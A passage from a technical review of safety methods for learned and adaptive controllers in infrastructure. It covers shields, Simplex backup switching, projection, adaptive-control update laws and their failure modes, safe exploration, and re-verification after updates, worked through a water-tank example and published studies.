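Each certificate in the previous section applies to one closed loop, and engineers may be unable to find one for a large neural network or a complicated plant. They can instead leave the learned controller unproved and add a shield, a simpler component that checks each command and replaces any that could lead out of the safe set. The proof covers the shield and the plant and allows for any command the network might issue, so it holds regardless of the network's size or how well it was trained.

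*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts shielding and projection, which override unsafe commands during operation, among the methods that can enforce a limit at every step. By contrast, penalties during training only encourage a controller to respect the limit. The constrained agents that did badly on RL2Grid relied on penalties.

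### The tank's safe commands

The tank's shield needs only two inequalities. The next level is lowest with a worn pump and high demand, and highest with a new pump and low demand. Keeping both extremes between 1 and 5 metres requires

h + 0.8u − 0.6 ≥ 1, so u ≥ (1.6 − h)/0.8

h + u − 0.2 ≤ 5, so u ≤ 5.2 − h

The pump must run at 0.75 or more when the water level is 1 metre, and at 0.2 or less when it is 5 metres. Between 1.6 and 4.2 metres, every command from 0 to 1 is safe. The lower limit on the command matters only below 1.6 metres and never exceeds 0.75, while the upper limit matters only above 4.2 metres and never drops below 0.2. Every level in the safe set therefore has at least one safe command, and every safe command leads to another level in the safe set. The tank stays within its limits indefinitely, whatever network is attached.

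The trained policy already obeys both limits at every level, so this shield would never change its commands. But with a new pump and demand constant at 0.2, the controller that always runs the pump at half power fills the tank to 5 metres, and from then on the shield cuts its command from 0.5 to 0.2 every hour. The tank doesn't overflow, but it stays at its upper limit for as long as demand is low.

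### When no safe command is left

A shield that checks only the next state can accept a command that leaves it with no safe choice afterwards. Suppose the pump can change its speed by at most 0.5 an hour and is running at full power when the level is 4.2 metres. The shield accepts another hour at full power, because the level can't pass 5 metres in that time. But if the level reaches 5 metres, the pump can slow only to half power, and the level can rise to 5.3 metres an hour later. A correct shield has to refuse full power at any level above 3.9 metres, since the level could rise by 0.8 metres in the first hour and another 0.3 in the second.

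A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some command keeps the plant in the set under every allowed disturbance. A shield needs such a set, and the safe set may not be one. The original tank's safe set is controlled invariant as long as demand never exceeds 0.8 metres an hour, the most a worn pump can add.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, has two controllers and a decision module that switches between them. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the plant. The baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the plant safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states, called recoverable states. Before each command from the advanced controller takes effect, the decision module checks that the plant can't become unsafe during the next control period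 and that it will end the period in a recoverable state. If either check fails, the baseline controller takes over.

For the tank, the backup could run the pump at full power below 3 metres and stop it otherwise. This rule keeps the level in the safe set from any starting level between 1 and 5 metres, so all of those levels are recoverable. The decision module can use the two inequalities above to check the network's commands. If the network proposes half power (0.5) at 4.9 metres, where the limit is 0.3, the backup takes over and stops the pump.

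A safety guarantee requires proof that the backup keeps the system safe when it takes over in any recoverable state and that the check never misses a dangerous command. The check must also always finish within one control period. The heating network in Darmstadt had a backup too, but it took over only after the temperature had left its permitted range, so it could shorten a violation but not prevent one.

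Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested the full design on a simulated microgrid, a small local network that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. They tested three configurations: solar panels connected to the main grid, solar panels with a diesel generator, and solar panels with a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the solar inverter's voltage, which had to stay within 3 percent of 0.48 kilovolts. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional rule that responds in proportion to a deviation.

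The backup has a barrier certificate B, here with the sign reversed so that B is positive in recoverable states. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module estimates the value that B will have one period later if the network's command takes effect. It does this with a Taylor expansion, which adds to the present value of B its rate of change times the elapsed time, and then smaller corrections. If λ is the largest possible error of the estimate, the backup takes over when

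estimated B − λ ≤ 0

It also takes over if the plant is close to leaving the region for which the researchers calculated λ. The certificates here are polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms, and evaluating them is much faster than computing a reachable set at every step, as an earlier design did.

The published proof has a gap because the condition uses the estimate for the end of the period, but the theorem treats it as a lower limit for the whole period. B could fall below zero partway through and recover before the end, although this is unlikely within 3.2 milliseconds. Checking the lowest value of the estimate over the period would close the gap.

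A cautious switch could also hand control to the backup so early that the network hardly ever runs. To test this, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the backup took over after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have passed its limit. With the real network, the switch never acted in 100 ordinary ten-second runs of each configuration. The network brought the voltage close to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on the configuration, while the backup took 102 to 116 milliseconds.

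The researchers then looked for small changes to the network's input that would make it issue a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states, they found eight such cases for one configuration, six for another and five for the third. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the backup in place. The ordinary runs had not revealed these flaws, which is a good argument for having the switch.

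### Choosing the nearest safe command

Switching discards the network's command completely. Projection changes it as little as possible, by solving

minimise (u − proposed u)² over all safe commands u

If the network proposes half power at 4.9 metres, projection runs the pump at 0.3 instead of stopping it. For one pump, projection takes two comparisons. With many commands, it is an optimisation problem that a solver has to finish within every control period. If the safe commands form a convex set, the problem is convex and therefore much easier to solve reliably. The engineer still has to prove that the set is never empty.

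In 2021 two studies applied this idea to power systems in different ways. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, avoided the solver. They computed a controlled invariant set for the frequencies and rotor angles of a small grid, together with a simple linear controller that keeps the grid inside it. The network's output v, between −1 and 1, then selects a safe command relative to the linear controller's command u₀. With a single command, their formula becomes

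u = u₀ + v × (distance from u₀ to the safe limit on that side)

At 4.9 metres, the tank's safe commands run from 0 to 0.3. If u₀ is 0.1, an output of 1 gives 0.3, an output of 0.5 gives 0.2, and an output of −1 gives 0. Every output corresponds to a different safe command, so no command needs correcting.

The simulated grid had nine buses, three generators, three loads and three controllable sources such as batteries, with a new command every 50 milliseconds. The rotor angles could deviate by at most 0.1 radians. The shielded network stayed within this limit even during training, and its costs were lower than those of the linear controller. A network trained with penalties exceeded the limit early in training, learned to stay within it, and then exceeded it again in testing.

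The proof covers linearised equations with bounded disturbances, and the simulated grid appears to have followed the same equations, so the test provides little evidence about a real grid. Tabas and Zhang also left changes in the grid's layout to later work. If an operator switches a line, the invariant set may no longer be valid.

In *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) made a true projection the last layer of the network. On a simulated 37-bus feeder, their controller set the inverters once a second for a week, more than 600,000 steps. The voltage stayed within its limits throughout, even though the network began with random weights. A conventional scheme that adjusts reactive power according to voltage had over-voltage violations 22 percent of the time.

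This impressive test result isn't a worst-case guarantee, because Chen and colleagues derived the safe commands from an approximate model and disturbance forecasts without allowing for the largest possible forecast error. By the calculation for test records with no violations, 168 clean hours support an upper limit of only about 0.018 violations an hour. In their second test, on heating a building, the temperature sometimes left its comfort band when the heating was already at its limit. The set of safe commands was then empty, so no command could have kept the temperature within the band.

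### Simulating a command before allowing it

Safety limits on switching commands in a transmission grid are hard to write as inequalities, because each command redirects power across many lines. A shield can instead run a quick simulation of the proposed command. Malik built a shield for Grid2Op that rejects a command if the simulated loading of any line exceeds a threshold. The details are unclear, because the paper's main text sets the threshold at 1.0 (a line's full capacity) and substitutes the nearest safe command, while the appendix sets it at 0.98 and replaces the command with no action.

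Malik describes safety as a "runtime invariant" that does not depend on the policy's quality, but acknowledges that the shield simulates only one step ahead. The paper does not show that an acceptable command will exist at the step after that. Grid2Op disconnects a line only after it has been overloaded for more than two steps, so a command's worst effects may come after the simulated step. A formal guarantee would also have to cover every disturbance that could occur during the step, including a sudden outage.

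The results on the 14-substation grid, with episodes capped at 200 steps, show performance without such a proof. In the hierarchical design, the learned policy picks an action from a short list of prepared switching actions, and a second layer checks and executes it. Peak loading is the highest loading on any line in each episode, averaged over episodes.

| Conditions | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejected commands per episode |
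|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | PPO alone | 164 | 0.92 | none |
| Normal | PPO with shield | 188 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Normal | Random commands with shield | 102 | 0.96 | not reported |
| Forced line outage | PPO alone | 50 | 1.21 | none |
| Forced line outage | PPO with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Forced line outage | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped PPO, but it did not guarantee safety for every policy. Random commands that passed its check kept the grid running for only about half an episode, even in normal conditions. After a line outage, PPO with the shield still loaded some line to 114 percent of its capacity on average. An outage can overload a line whatever the controller does next, and the shield then has no safe command to substitute.

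The hierarchical design did far better, but there is little evidence that the shield was the reason. The shield rejected only one command in every four episodes, and the study reports no outage test of the same policy without it. On a larger grid with 118 substations, all four versions that Malik compared survived every step, including plain PPO without a shield. Plain PPO's average peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full design. That test was too easy to show whether the shield is useful on a large grid.

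One way to give such a shield a formal guarantee is to combine it with a Simplex backup. The shield would simulate the proposed command followed by the backup's commands, and accept the proposed command only if the plant reaches a recoverable state without breaking a limit. The simulation would have to cover all possible disturbances, as in a reachability proof, and somebody would have to prove that the backup is safe from that state onward. For a grid with 118 substations, both tasks run into the size limits described in the previous two sections. Speed is less of a problem, because a grid controller that acts every five minutes has time for many simulations, and Malik reports that the checks added a negligible amount to the simulator's running time.

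### Wrong models, bad sensors and late commands

A correctly proved shield still depends on its plant model, and projection is especially sensitive to model errors because it often picks a command at the edge of the safe range. Suppose the water company installs a stronger pump (θ = 1.2) and forgets to update the shield. At 4.6 metres the network proposes full power and the shield reduces it to 0.6. The new pump then adds 0.72 metres, and with low demand the level reaches 5.12. Calculating the limits with a margin for θ would prevent this but would also restrict the pump unnecessarily.

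In the microgrid study, the backup took over when the voltage was, on average, still 0.46 percent below its limit. For that configuration, the simplified model used in the proof differed from the detailed simulator by at most 0.08 percent in 100 comparison runs, so the margin was comfortable in practice. But the proof doesn't account for this difference, and Damare and colleagues left noise and other uncertainty to future work.

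Models learned from data can be much worse. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a shield with a learned model on a simulated walking robot. The shield reduced violations from 77.8 to 37.0 percent, but a controller without a shield, trained with automatically adjusted penalties, had only 3.3 percent. The paper attributes the shield's poor result to large model error and to the robot regularly entering the unsafe region, where the shield can no longer certify anything and may accept any command. Although the test used a robot rather than a power plant, it shows that a shield with a bad model can do worse than the penalties it is supposed to improve on.

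A faulty sensor can make a shield useless. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 3 metres, every command from 0 to 1 appears safe, and the shield keeps allowing half power even when the tank is about to overflow. Like the high-level alarm in the earlier example, a shield that shares a sensor with the controller isn't independent protection.

Delay is dangerous for a similar reason. An hour-old reading may show 4.2 metres when the tank is already at 5. The shield then accepts full power, and the level can reach 5.8 metres. The danger depends on where the delay occurs. In the microgrid study, the network ran on a computer off campus, and each exchange took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the control period. But the decision module ran inside the simulator, so it could check each late command against the current state. A late command should therefore reduce performance but not safety.

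The shield's own response can also be too slow. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) describes shields that keep the grid's frequency within limits using only measurements at each inverter. The safety proof is for an ideal shield that finds the right correction immediately. The practical version approaches that correction gradually, and the paper bounds how far the grid's behaviour can differ as a result. In simulations of a 39-bus grid, the frequency went outside its limits when the shields reacted too slowly or when the inverters ran out of power. The paper leaves delays in measurement and actuation to future work.

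### Constant intervention

Each intervention replaces a command that training favoured, usually with a worse one. On the microgrid, the backup took 40 to 50 percent longer than the network to settle the voltage. The backup also has to hand control back, and if it does so too soon, the two controllers may keep alternating. Damare and colleagues make the backup wait until the plant is likely to stay safe for several more periods. In the runs with manipulated inputs, control returned to the network after 7 to 19 steps on average, or less than a tenth of a second.

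A shield that intervenes more often has more opportunities to fail. In Malik's outage tests, the shield rejected 23.6 PPO commands in about 13 hours of simulated operation. If a shield missed one in 1,000 dangerous commands, for instance because of a software fault, one would get through every 23 days under those conditions. With the hierarchical policy, that would happen less than once every seven years. The number of interventions is therefore worth reporting alongside the failures, and operators can use a rising number as a warning that the network no longer suits the plant.

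For some controllers, one can prove that the shield eventually stops intervening. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) considers an inverter whose shield keeps the current below a fixed maximum. Under one of the paper's assumptions, the shield intervenes only a finite number of times and then stays off permanently. Such a result requires knowledge of the controller, but a shield for an unproved network is supposed to work without that knowledge.

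### Training behind a shield

Designers can add the shield after training or train the network with it in place. Chen and colleagues point out that adding it afterwards can reduce overall performance because the training doesn't account for the shield's corrections. The network may have learned a plan that works only if its commands take effect unchanged.

Training with the shield in place creates a different problem, because the network can drift towards proposals that are dangerous without the shield. At 4.9 metres, the tank's shield turns proposals of 0.5 and 1 into the same command, 0.3. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favour the milder one. Chen and colleagues pass information about the projection back to the network during training and recommend an additional training term to make this more robust. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer* (Shi, Feng and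 colleagues, 2023) penalises the corrections in a simulated voltage-control task and reports that the safety layer then improves the policy as well as correcting it.

With a penalty of c × (proposed u − executed u)², if the shield executes 0.3 at 4.9 metres, the penalty is 0.49c for a proposal of 1 and 0.04c for a proposal of 0.5, so training pushes the network's proposals towards 0.3. But a large penalty can also make the network stay away from the edge of the safe range when running close to it would save money. Engineers can check how much a network depends on its shield by running it in simulation with the shield switched off and counting the violations.

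## Keeping a guarantee while the controller learns

A plant can become unstable while its adaptive controller changes, even if each version of the controller has been proved stable separately. Take a plant with two state variables, x and y. Controller A makes the next x equal to 2y and the next y zero. Controller B makes the next y equal to 2x and the next x zero. Either one alone brings the plant to rest within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with B, a plant that starts at x = 1 and y = 0 moves to y = 2, then to x = 4, and its state grows fourfold every two steps.

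Engineers have three main ways to keep a guarantee while the controller learns. They can prove a property of the update rule, prove that the plant stays safe for every parameter value the rule can reach, or freeze the controller and verify each new version before installing it.

### An update rule with a proof

In model-reference adaptive control, the engineer writes a reference model, an equation for how the plant should behave, and the controller adjusts its parameters until the plant behaves that way. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early version from 1958, the MIT rule, which moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the present error. The rule could make a plant unstable, especially with a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Researchers later started from a Lyapunov function instead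 and chose the update rule so that this function never increases.

The derivation is short for the water tank, if the controller adjusts the pump continuously instead of once an hour. Suppose that the pump's effectiveness θ and the demand d are constant but unknown. The plant and the reference model are

rate of change of h = θu − d

rate of change of hₘ = −0.5(hₘ − 3)

where hₘ is the level the tank should have as it approaches 3 metres. Let s = −0.5(h − 3), the rate at which the level ought to rise from where it is now. The controller uses

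u = q + ps

The parameter q is the command that holds the level steady, and p converts a desired rate of rise into pump power. If the controller knew the plant, it would choose p* = 1/θ and q* = d/θ, and the tank would follow the reference model exactly. With any other values, the tracking error e = h − hₘ follows

rate of change of e = −0.5e + θ[(p − p*)s + (q − q*)]

The update law is

rate of change of p = −γes

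rate of change of q = −γe

where γ sets the speed of learning. The Lyapunov function adds the squared tracking error to the squared parameter errors:

V = e² + (θ/γ)[(p − p*)² + (q − q*)²]

When V is differentiated, every term that contains an unknown parameter error cancels, because the update law was chosen to make them cancel. What remains is

rate of change of V = −e²

So V never rises, which keeps e, p and q within limits set by the starting value of V. The sum of e² over all time can't exceed that starting value. Because this sum is finite and e can't change arbitrarily fast, e must approach zero. The controller needs no estimate of θ for this, but its designer must know that more pumping raises the level.

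A similar proof covers a neural network if only its last layer adapts, because the command then depends linearly on the changing weights. Annaswamy and Fradkov found very few results for networks whose hidden layers also adapt, because convergence is then very hard to prove. Methods that account for pump limits guarantee bounded behaviour only from some starting states if the plant is not stable on its own.

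A controller that issues hourly commands operates in discrete time. Vernade and colleagues point out that the cancellation then leaves extra terms, so a rigorous proof typically also requires slow enough learning or a modified update law.

### Good control with wrong parameters

The proof does not show that p and q become correct. Suppose θ is 0.8 and demand is 0.4, so the correct values are p* = 1.25 and q* = 0.5. The controller starts with p = 1 and q = 0.5 and learns at γ = 0.1, and both the tank and the reference model start at 3.5 metres. The tank lags behind the reference model by up to about 4 centimetres. After a day the error is below a millimetre, but p has only risen to about 1.001.

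At 3 metres s is zero, so p no longer affects the command and there is nothing left to correct. The controller has reached the command that holds the tank steady without determining how effective the pump is. Vernade and colleagues consider it a notable achievement that many adaptive controllers work well without identifying the plant. That is enough for a water company that wants only a steady level, but it would be a mistake to infer the pump's condition from p or to use p in a shield's safety limits.

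The guarantee is also rather loose before the system reaches its target. V starts at 0.5 in this example, so the proof bounds the tracking error at 0.71 metres, about 18 times the real maximum. If the tank started near the edge of its safe set, that bound would not rule out a violation.

### When the plant differs from the model

The crash of an X-15, an American rocket plane, was an early warning about adaptive control. One of the three X-15s had an autopilot that raised its own gain (the strength of its response to an error) until it detected a small oscillation, then lowered it. On 15 November 1967, this aircraft went into a spin at high altitude. It recovered, but the autopilot then began to oscillate in pitch and failed to lower its gain as the aircraft fell into denser air. The aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. Investigators also pointed to an electrical disturbance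 and to Adams misreading an instrument, so the adaptive autopilot was only part of the cause.

A Lyapunov proof would not necessarily have prevented such an accident, because a proved update rule can fail when the plant differs from its model. The tank shows how. Suppose that waves on the surface make the sensor reading swing by 10 centimetres either way, too fast for the pump to affect the true level. The tank is at its 3-metre target. The controller mistakes the reading y for the level, so it calculates e as y − 3 and s as −0.5(y − 3), and its update law becomes

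rate of change of p = 0.5γ(y − 3)²

A square can't be negative, so p can only rise. With γ = 0.1, it rises by about 0.006 a day.

In the simple equation, a larger p only makes the controller respond more strongly. But if the pump responds half an hour late, a delay the model leaves out, the loop becomes unstable when p reaches about 7.8. That takes roughly three years, and operators would see a steady tank for nearly all of that time. The test-hour formulas from the section on benchmarks assume a constant failure rate, so they would be badly wrong for this controller.

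Rohrs and colleagues published the best-known counterexample in the early 1980s. Their controller assumed a plant with one state, in which the output y follows

rate of change of y = −y + 2u

The simulated plant also had a much faster, well-damped response that the model omitted. Without this response, the command −ky keeps the plant stable for every positive gain k. With it, a standard stability calculation limits k to about 17. The simulation added a small sine wave to the output at 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles per second. At this frequency the simulated plant lags by half a cycle, so its output falls when the model predicts a rise. The feedback gain slowly drifted past its limit and the loop became unstable, although the reference signal was constant.

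Annaswamy and Fradkov explain the drift as a form of windup. The update law accumulates errors, as the integral term of a PID controller does, and a persistent disturbance can make the accumulated value grow without limit.

Sometimes the instability corrects itself for a while. The oscillation gives the update rule new information, the parameters return to reasonable values, and the plant stops oscillating until they drift again. Control theorists call this bursting. It is hard to diagnose because the parameters may be fine by the time an engineer checks them.

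Adaptive control is still usable despite these failures. Annaswamy and Fradkov list commercial products for process plants going back to the 1980s, and applications that include paper machines, cement mills, and heating and ventilation. But the basic update law needs some modification before it controls real equipment, even though it has a proof.

### Repairs and their assumptions

A dead zone stops the update while the measured error is small. If the tank's controller updates p only when the error exceeds 10 centimetres, the waves no longer change p. But the level may stay up to 10 centimetres from its reference. The engineer also has to know how large the disturbance can get, because waves of 15 centimetres would start the drift again.

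Projection keeps the parameters inside a fixed range. In the tank, θ lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and demand between 0.2 and 0.6, so p* must lie between 1 and 1.25, and q* between 0.2 and 0.75. With p and q kept in these ranges, the waves can push p no higher than 1.25, far below the unstable value of 7.8. The proof still holds because moving a parameter back to the edge of the range brings it closer to the correct value, provided the correct value is inside the range. If θ falls to 0.6, p* becomes 1.67, which is outside the range, and the proof no longer applies.

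Normalisation divides the update by a quantity that grows with the signals, such as 1 + s². This prevents a large signal from causing an excessive parameter change, which matters most for controllers that act in steps. With the waves, s² is at most 0.0025, so the drift is almost as fast as without normalisation.

Leakage constantly pulls each parameter towards a preset value. This prevents unlimited drift but also pulls correct parameters away from their true values. Vernade and colleagues note that leakage and projection may leave a control error whose size depends on unknown quantities. They mention that a newer design, deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, can make this error arbitrarily small even when the plant's parameters are very uncertain.

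Unmodeled dynamics and delays are harder to handle than bounded disturbances. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, many of the available proofs for these cases use projection. Projection requires the engineer to know limits on the parameters in advance, although adaptive control was attractive partly because it did not need such knowledge.

### Safe for every parameter the rule can reach

Once projection limits the parameters, an engineer can ignore the update rule and prove safety for the whole permitted range. Return to hourly commands, with θ and demand changing every hour within their usual limits. The controller is

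u = q − 0.5p(h − 3), cut off at 0 and 1

with p between 1 and 1.25 and q between 0.2 and 0.75. Below 1.4 metres, every permitted controller runs the pump at full power, so the level rises by 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Above 4.5 metres, every permitted controller stops the pump, so the level falls. From any level in between, the next level lies between 1.6 and 4.3 metres. The safe set from 1 to 5 metres is therefore invariant, even if p and q jump to new values every hour.

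This proof treats the parameters as one more disturbance. It holds however well or badly the learning rule works, even if the rule has a software bug, as long as p and q stay within their limits. The limits matter because if the rule could raise q to 1.5 while p was 1, the controller would run the pump at half power at 5 metres, and the level could reach 5.3 metres an hour later.

For larger plants, the equivalent is a single barrier certificate or Lyapunov function that works for all permitted parameters. Controllers A and B at the start of this section have no common Lyapunov function, because alternating between them is unstable. Even when a common certificate exists, a verifier must handle thousands of extra uncertain quantities if the network has thousands of adjustable weights, and the verifier's bounds are likely to become too loose to use. Adapting only a few gains around a frozen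 network is much easier to verify.

### Why learning needs variation

Learning the pump's effectiveness would allow tighter limits, but the controller has to run the pump in ways that reveal it. After an hour at a constant command, θ equals the rise in level plus the demand, divided by u. If demand is known to within 0.05 metres, the estimate has an error of at most

0.05 / u

An hour at u = 0.5 determines θ to within ±0.1, but an hour at u = 0.05 only to within ±1, which is useless when the plausible range is 0.8 to 1.0. Averaging 100 hours at u = 0.05 would typically reduce the error to ±0.1 if the demand errors are random and independent, but not if the demand meter always errs in the same direction.

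It gets harder if the average demand is unknown too. Running the pump at a constant speed reveals only θu − d, and many combinations of θ and d fit the same measurement. Two hours at different speeds, u₁ and u₂, allow the controller to subtract one result from the other. If each hour's demand is within 0.05 of the unknown average, θ then has an error of at most

0.1 / |u₁ − u₂|

Speeds of 0.3 and 0.7 give ±0.25, and speeds of 0.48 and 0.52 give ±2.5.

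Persistent excitation is the general condition for this kind of learning. Let φ denote the vector of numbers that multiply the unknown parameters, here (u, −1). In every window of some fixed length, the sum of φφᵀ must stay above a fixed positive multiple of the identity matrix. For the tank, the determinant of this sum over two hours is (u₁ − u₂)², so the pump speed must keep changing. Sarker, Gaudio and Annaswamy (2020), in *Parameter Estimation Bounds Based on the Theory of Spectral Lines*, cite the standard result that, under this condition and without noise, the estimates converge exponentially to the true values.

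Excitation also protects against drift. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a theorem that an adaptive system stays bounded if its excitation is large enough compared with the disturbance. They also describe a partial converse, in which the parameter diverges when the excitation is too small.

Operators, however, try to avoid this variation. They want steady levels, steady voltages and as few pump starts as possible, so the controller learns less from a plant that runs well. Machine-learning researchers often add random noise to the commands to create variation. Sarker and colleagues object that this randomness can cause unexpected behaviour in critical systems, that Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and that it can excite fast responses missing from the model. They propose adding a few chosen sine waves instead, and prove error bounds that hold after a finite amount of data, even when the model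 omits some dynamics. Their method assumes that the plant is already stable. In a waterworks, the sine waves would be slow, planned variations in pump speed, small enough for the tank to absorb.

### Learned limits and safe exploration

A controller can keep a confidence set, the set of parameter values still consistent with the data. The set may be certain to contain the true values, as in the tank, or contain them with a stated probability. If the hour at u = 0.5 shows that θ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the original range was 0.8 to 1.0, the set narrows to 0.9 to 1.0.

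The shield from the previous section can use this immediately. Its minimum pump command is (1.6 − h) divided by the smallest possible θ. At a level of 1 metre, this minimum falls from 0.75 to 0.67, which saves energy and keeps the guarantee.

Safe exploration means running only experiments that are safe for every parameter in the set. In the tank, every command is safe between 1.6 and 4.2 metres, so an operator could run the pump at any speed for an hour from 3 metres and learn θ without risk. At 1 metre, experiments must use at least 0.75 of full power. Each experiment shrinks the set, which may make more experiments safe.

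A safety limit has to assume the worst plausible case, but many learning algorithms with good average performance use the same confidence set to do the opposite. They act as though the most favourable plausible parameters were true, a principle called optimism. This is a good way to learn because the algorithm finds out quickly if it was wrong. If the tank's shield optimistically assumed θ = 1.0, it would require a command of only 0.6 at 1 metre. With a true θ of 0.9 and high demand, the level would then fall to 0.94 metres.

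A more basic weakness of learned limits is that the plant may change after the measurement. Suppose wear suddenly cuts θ to 0.6. At 1 metre with high demand, the shield that uses the learned limit runs the pump at 0.67, and the level falls to 0.80 metres. The original shield would have run it at 0.75, and the level would have fallen to 0.85 metres. Both shields let the level break its limit because θ has left the range that either allowed for, but the level falls further with the learned limit because learning had removed a margin that would have helped.

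The guarantee therefore depends on how fast the plant may change. If θ can fall by at most ρ per hour, a measured lower limit of 0.9 becomes

0.9 − ρ × hours since the measurement

With ρ = 0.001, the limit returns to 0.8 after 100 hours, and the controller needs another experiment to keep its advantage. If a blocked intake can halve θ in a minute, no past measurement justifies a tighter limit. An engineer has to base ρ on knowledge of how pumps fail, because a record of slow wear doesn't rule out sudden failures.

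### Starting without a model

In *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge*, Ho and Doyle (2020) present a controller that starts with almost no knowledge of the plant. The plant is linear, with constant but unknown dynamics and bounded disturbances of unknown size. At each step, the controller writes the present state as a weighted combination of past states. It then uses what followed those states to calculate a command that cancels the plant's expected movement.

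In a simple example, a plant has a single state that triples at every step when left alone. The state starts at 1, and the controller, which has no data yet, does nothing, so the state becomes 3. The controller has now recorded that 1 led to 3. Scaling that observation by three, it predicts that 3 will lead to 9 and issues a command of −9, which brings the next state to 3 × 3 − 9 = 0. With disturbances, the cancellation is inexact, but Ho and Doyle prove that such sharp growth can occur in only a limited number of steps and that the state stays bounded.

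This theorem is strong, but it would not be enough for an operator whose safe limit was 2, because the controller had to let the state grow before it could learn to stop it. The worst-case bound also depends on the unknown plant and disturbances, so nobody can calculate it in advance without the knowledge the method was designed not to need. The theorem requires a command that acts directly and without limits on every state variable, which a grid with a few controllable generators does not have. Ho and Doyle point out that competing methods need prior bounds or an initial controller that already stabilises the plant. Needing such a controller is a small drawback for infrastructure, where one is usually already running.

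### Low regret and rare disasters

A regret bound is an upper limit on the total performance lost to learning. Matni and colleagues describe an adaptive controller for linear plants with quadratic costs that estimates the plant, uses the best controller for that estimate, and adds random noise to keep learning. The variance of the noise at step t is proportional to 1/√t. If the initial estimates are accurate enough, then with high probability the regret after T steps grows only like √T.

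In a rough calculation, the √T comes from two terms. The noise adds cost in proportion to its variance, which shrinks like 1/√t and sums to about 2√T over T steps. The variance accumulated by step t is likewise about 2√t, so the squared error of the estimates falls like 1/√t. Near the best controller, the extra cost is proportional to this squared error, which adds a second term of order √T. Reducing the noise would make learning too slow, while increasing it would add too much cost directly. Over 10,000 steps, the noise term adds up to about 200 units, or 0.02 per step.

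A bound on total regret allows nearly all of it to fall in a single step. Suppose a tank controller has a cost of (h − 3)² each hour, where h is the water level in metres and 3 is the target, and a proved regret of at most √T after T hours. After a year, or 8,760 hours, the bound would permit a single hour with a cost about 94 above the best controller's. That corresponds to a level nearly 10 metres from the target, which is more than the tank can hold. After ten years, the bound on average regret is lower, but the excess it permits in a single hour is about three times as large.

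Matni and colleagues cite a result that, in problems with finitely many states, an algorithm with optimal regret may still make the worst possible mistake infinitely often. A PAC bound instead limits how many steps can be more than ε worse than optimal, but it doesn't limit how bad those steps are.

Constrained reinforcement learning has a similar gap. It usually requires the expected total of some safety cost to stay below a budget. If the budget is one unsafe hour a year, a controller that causes a 50-hour water outage once in 50 years complies, and so does one that lets the water level dip slightly for an hour every year, even though the outage would matter far more to the town. Hao and colleagues also note that as violations become rare, training provides less information about how to avoid them.

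### Safety during learning in recent work

Hao and colleagues (2026) replace the expected total with a function that estimates how dangerous a state is under the current policy. In its simplest form, for a deterministic policy, the function equals γᴺ, where γ is now the discount factor and N is the number of steps until the first violation, or zero if no violation occurs. Each policy update combines a direction that improves performance with one that reduces this risk. When the two conflict, the method removes the part of each that opposes the other. They prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, such an update both improves performance and reduces risk.

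That guarantee is more useful than a limit on average violations, but it covers only the direction of change, so a policy can become less risky with every update and still be unsafe. The proof also does not cover gradients estimated from samples, which real training uses. Discounting also gives distant disasters very little weight. With γ = 0.99 and hourly steps, an overflow certain to happen in 30 days scores 0.0007, lower than a 1-in-1,000 chance of one right now.

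In a simulated emergency-braking task, the trained policy was safe from every starting state tested, and its cost averaged 1.05 percent above the optimum. On four nonlinear control tasks, violation rates were low but not always zero. These results are for trained policies in simulation, so they don't show that a real plant would have been safe while the policy was learning.

Vernade and colleagues (2026) divided the work differently. They trained a reinforcement learning policy to make a simulated two-legged robot run, then froze it. The policy chose the joint angles, and a small adaptive controller drove the motors to try to reach them. When the researchers halved the friction in the joints, the policy's performance dropped sharply without adaptation but recovered with it.

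The arrangement is attractive for infrastructure because only a few gains change during operation. But the researchers had to depart from the theory to make it work. They used a tiny learning rate, limited the adapted gain to between −0.3 and 0.3, and replaced the usual tracking error with the error of a one-step prediction, because the robot's contacts with the ground made the original error uninformative. They say the guarantees available for linear plants no longer hold after this last change. They also call exploration that is stable, safe and efficient at once an open problem.

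### Verifying again after each update

The most conservative option is to learn in the background. A controller with fixed parameters runs the plant while a copy trains on the plant's data, and the copy takes over only after a verifier has proved that it has the required property. Every installed version therefore has an ordinary proof about fixed parameters.

Whether this is practical depends on how long the proof takes. The verification program CORA took 2 seconds to verify one of the two small navigation controllers mentioned earlier and 423 seconds to verify the other. Either time is short enough for a weekly update, but too long for a controller that changes its weights every second. The difference in time came from the training method, so an update could also turn an easily verified network into one for which no tool finds a proof in time.

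Small updates may not need a complete new proof. At every level where the tank's shield restricts the pump, the original policy's command is at least 0.2 inside the limit. Any new version whose command differs from the original by at most 0.2 at every level therefore keeps the tank between 1 and 5 metres. Checking that difference with a verifier is often easier than proving safety from scratch. Each new version has to be compared with the last fully verified one, because ten successive updates of 0.05 could add up to a change of 0.5.

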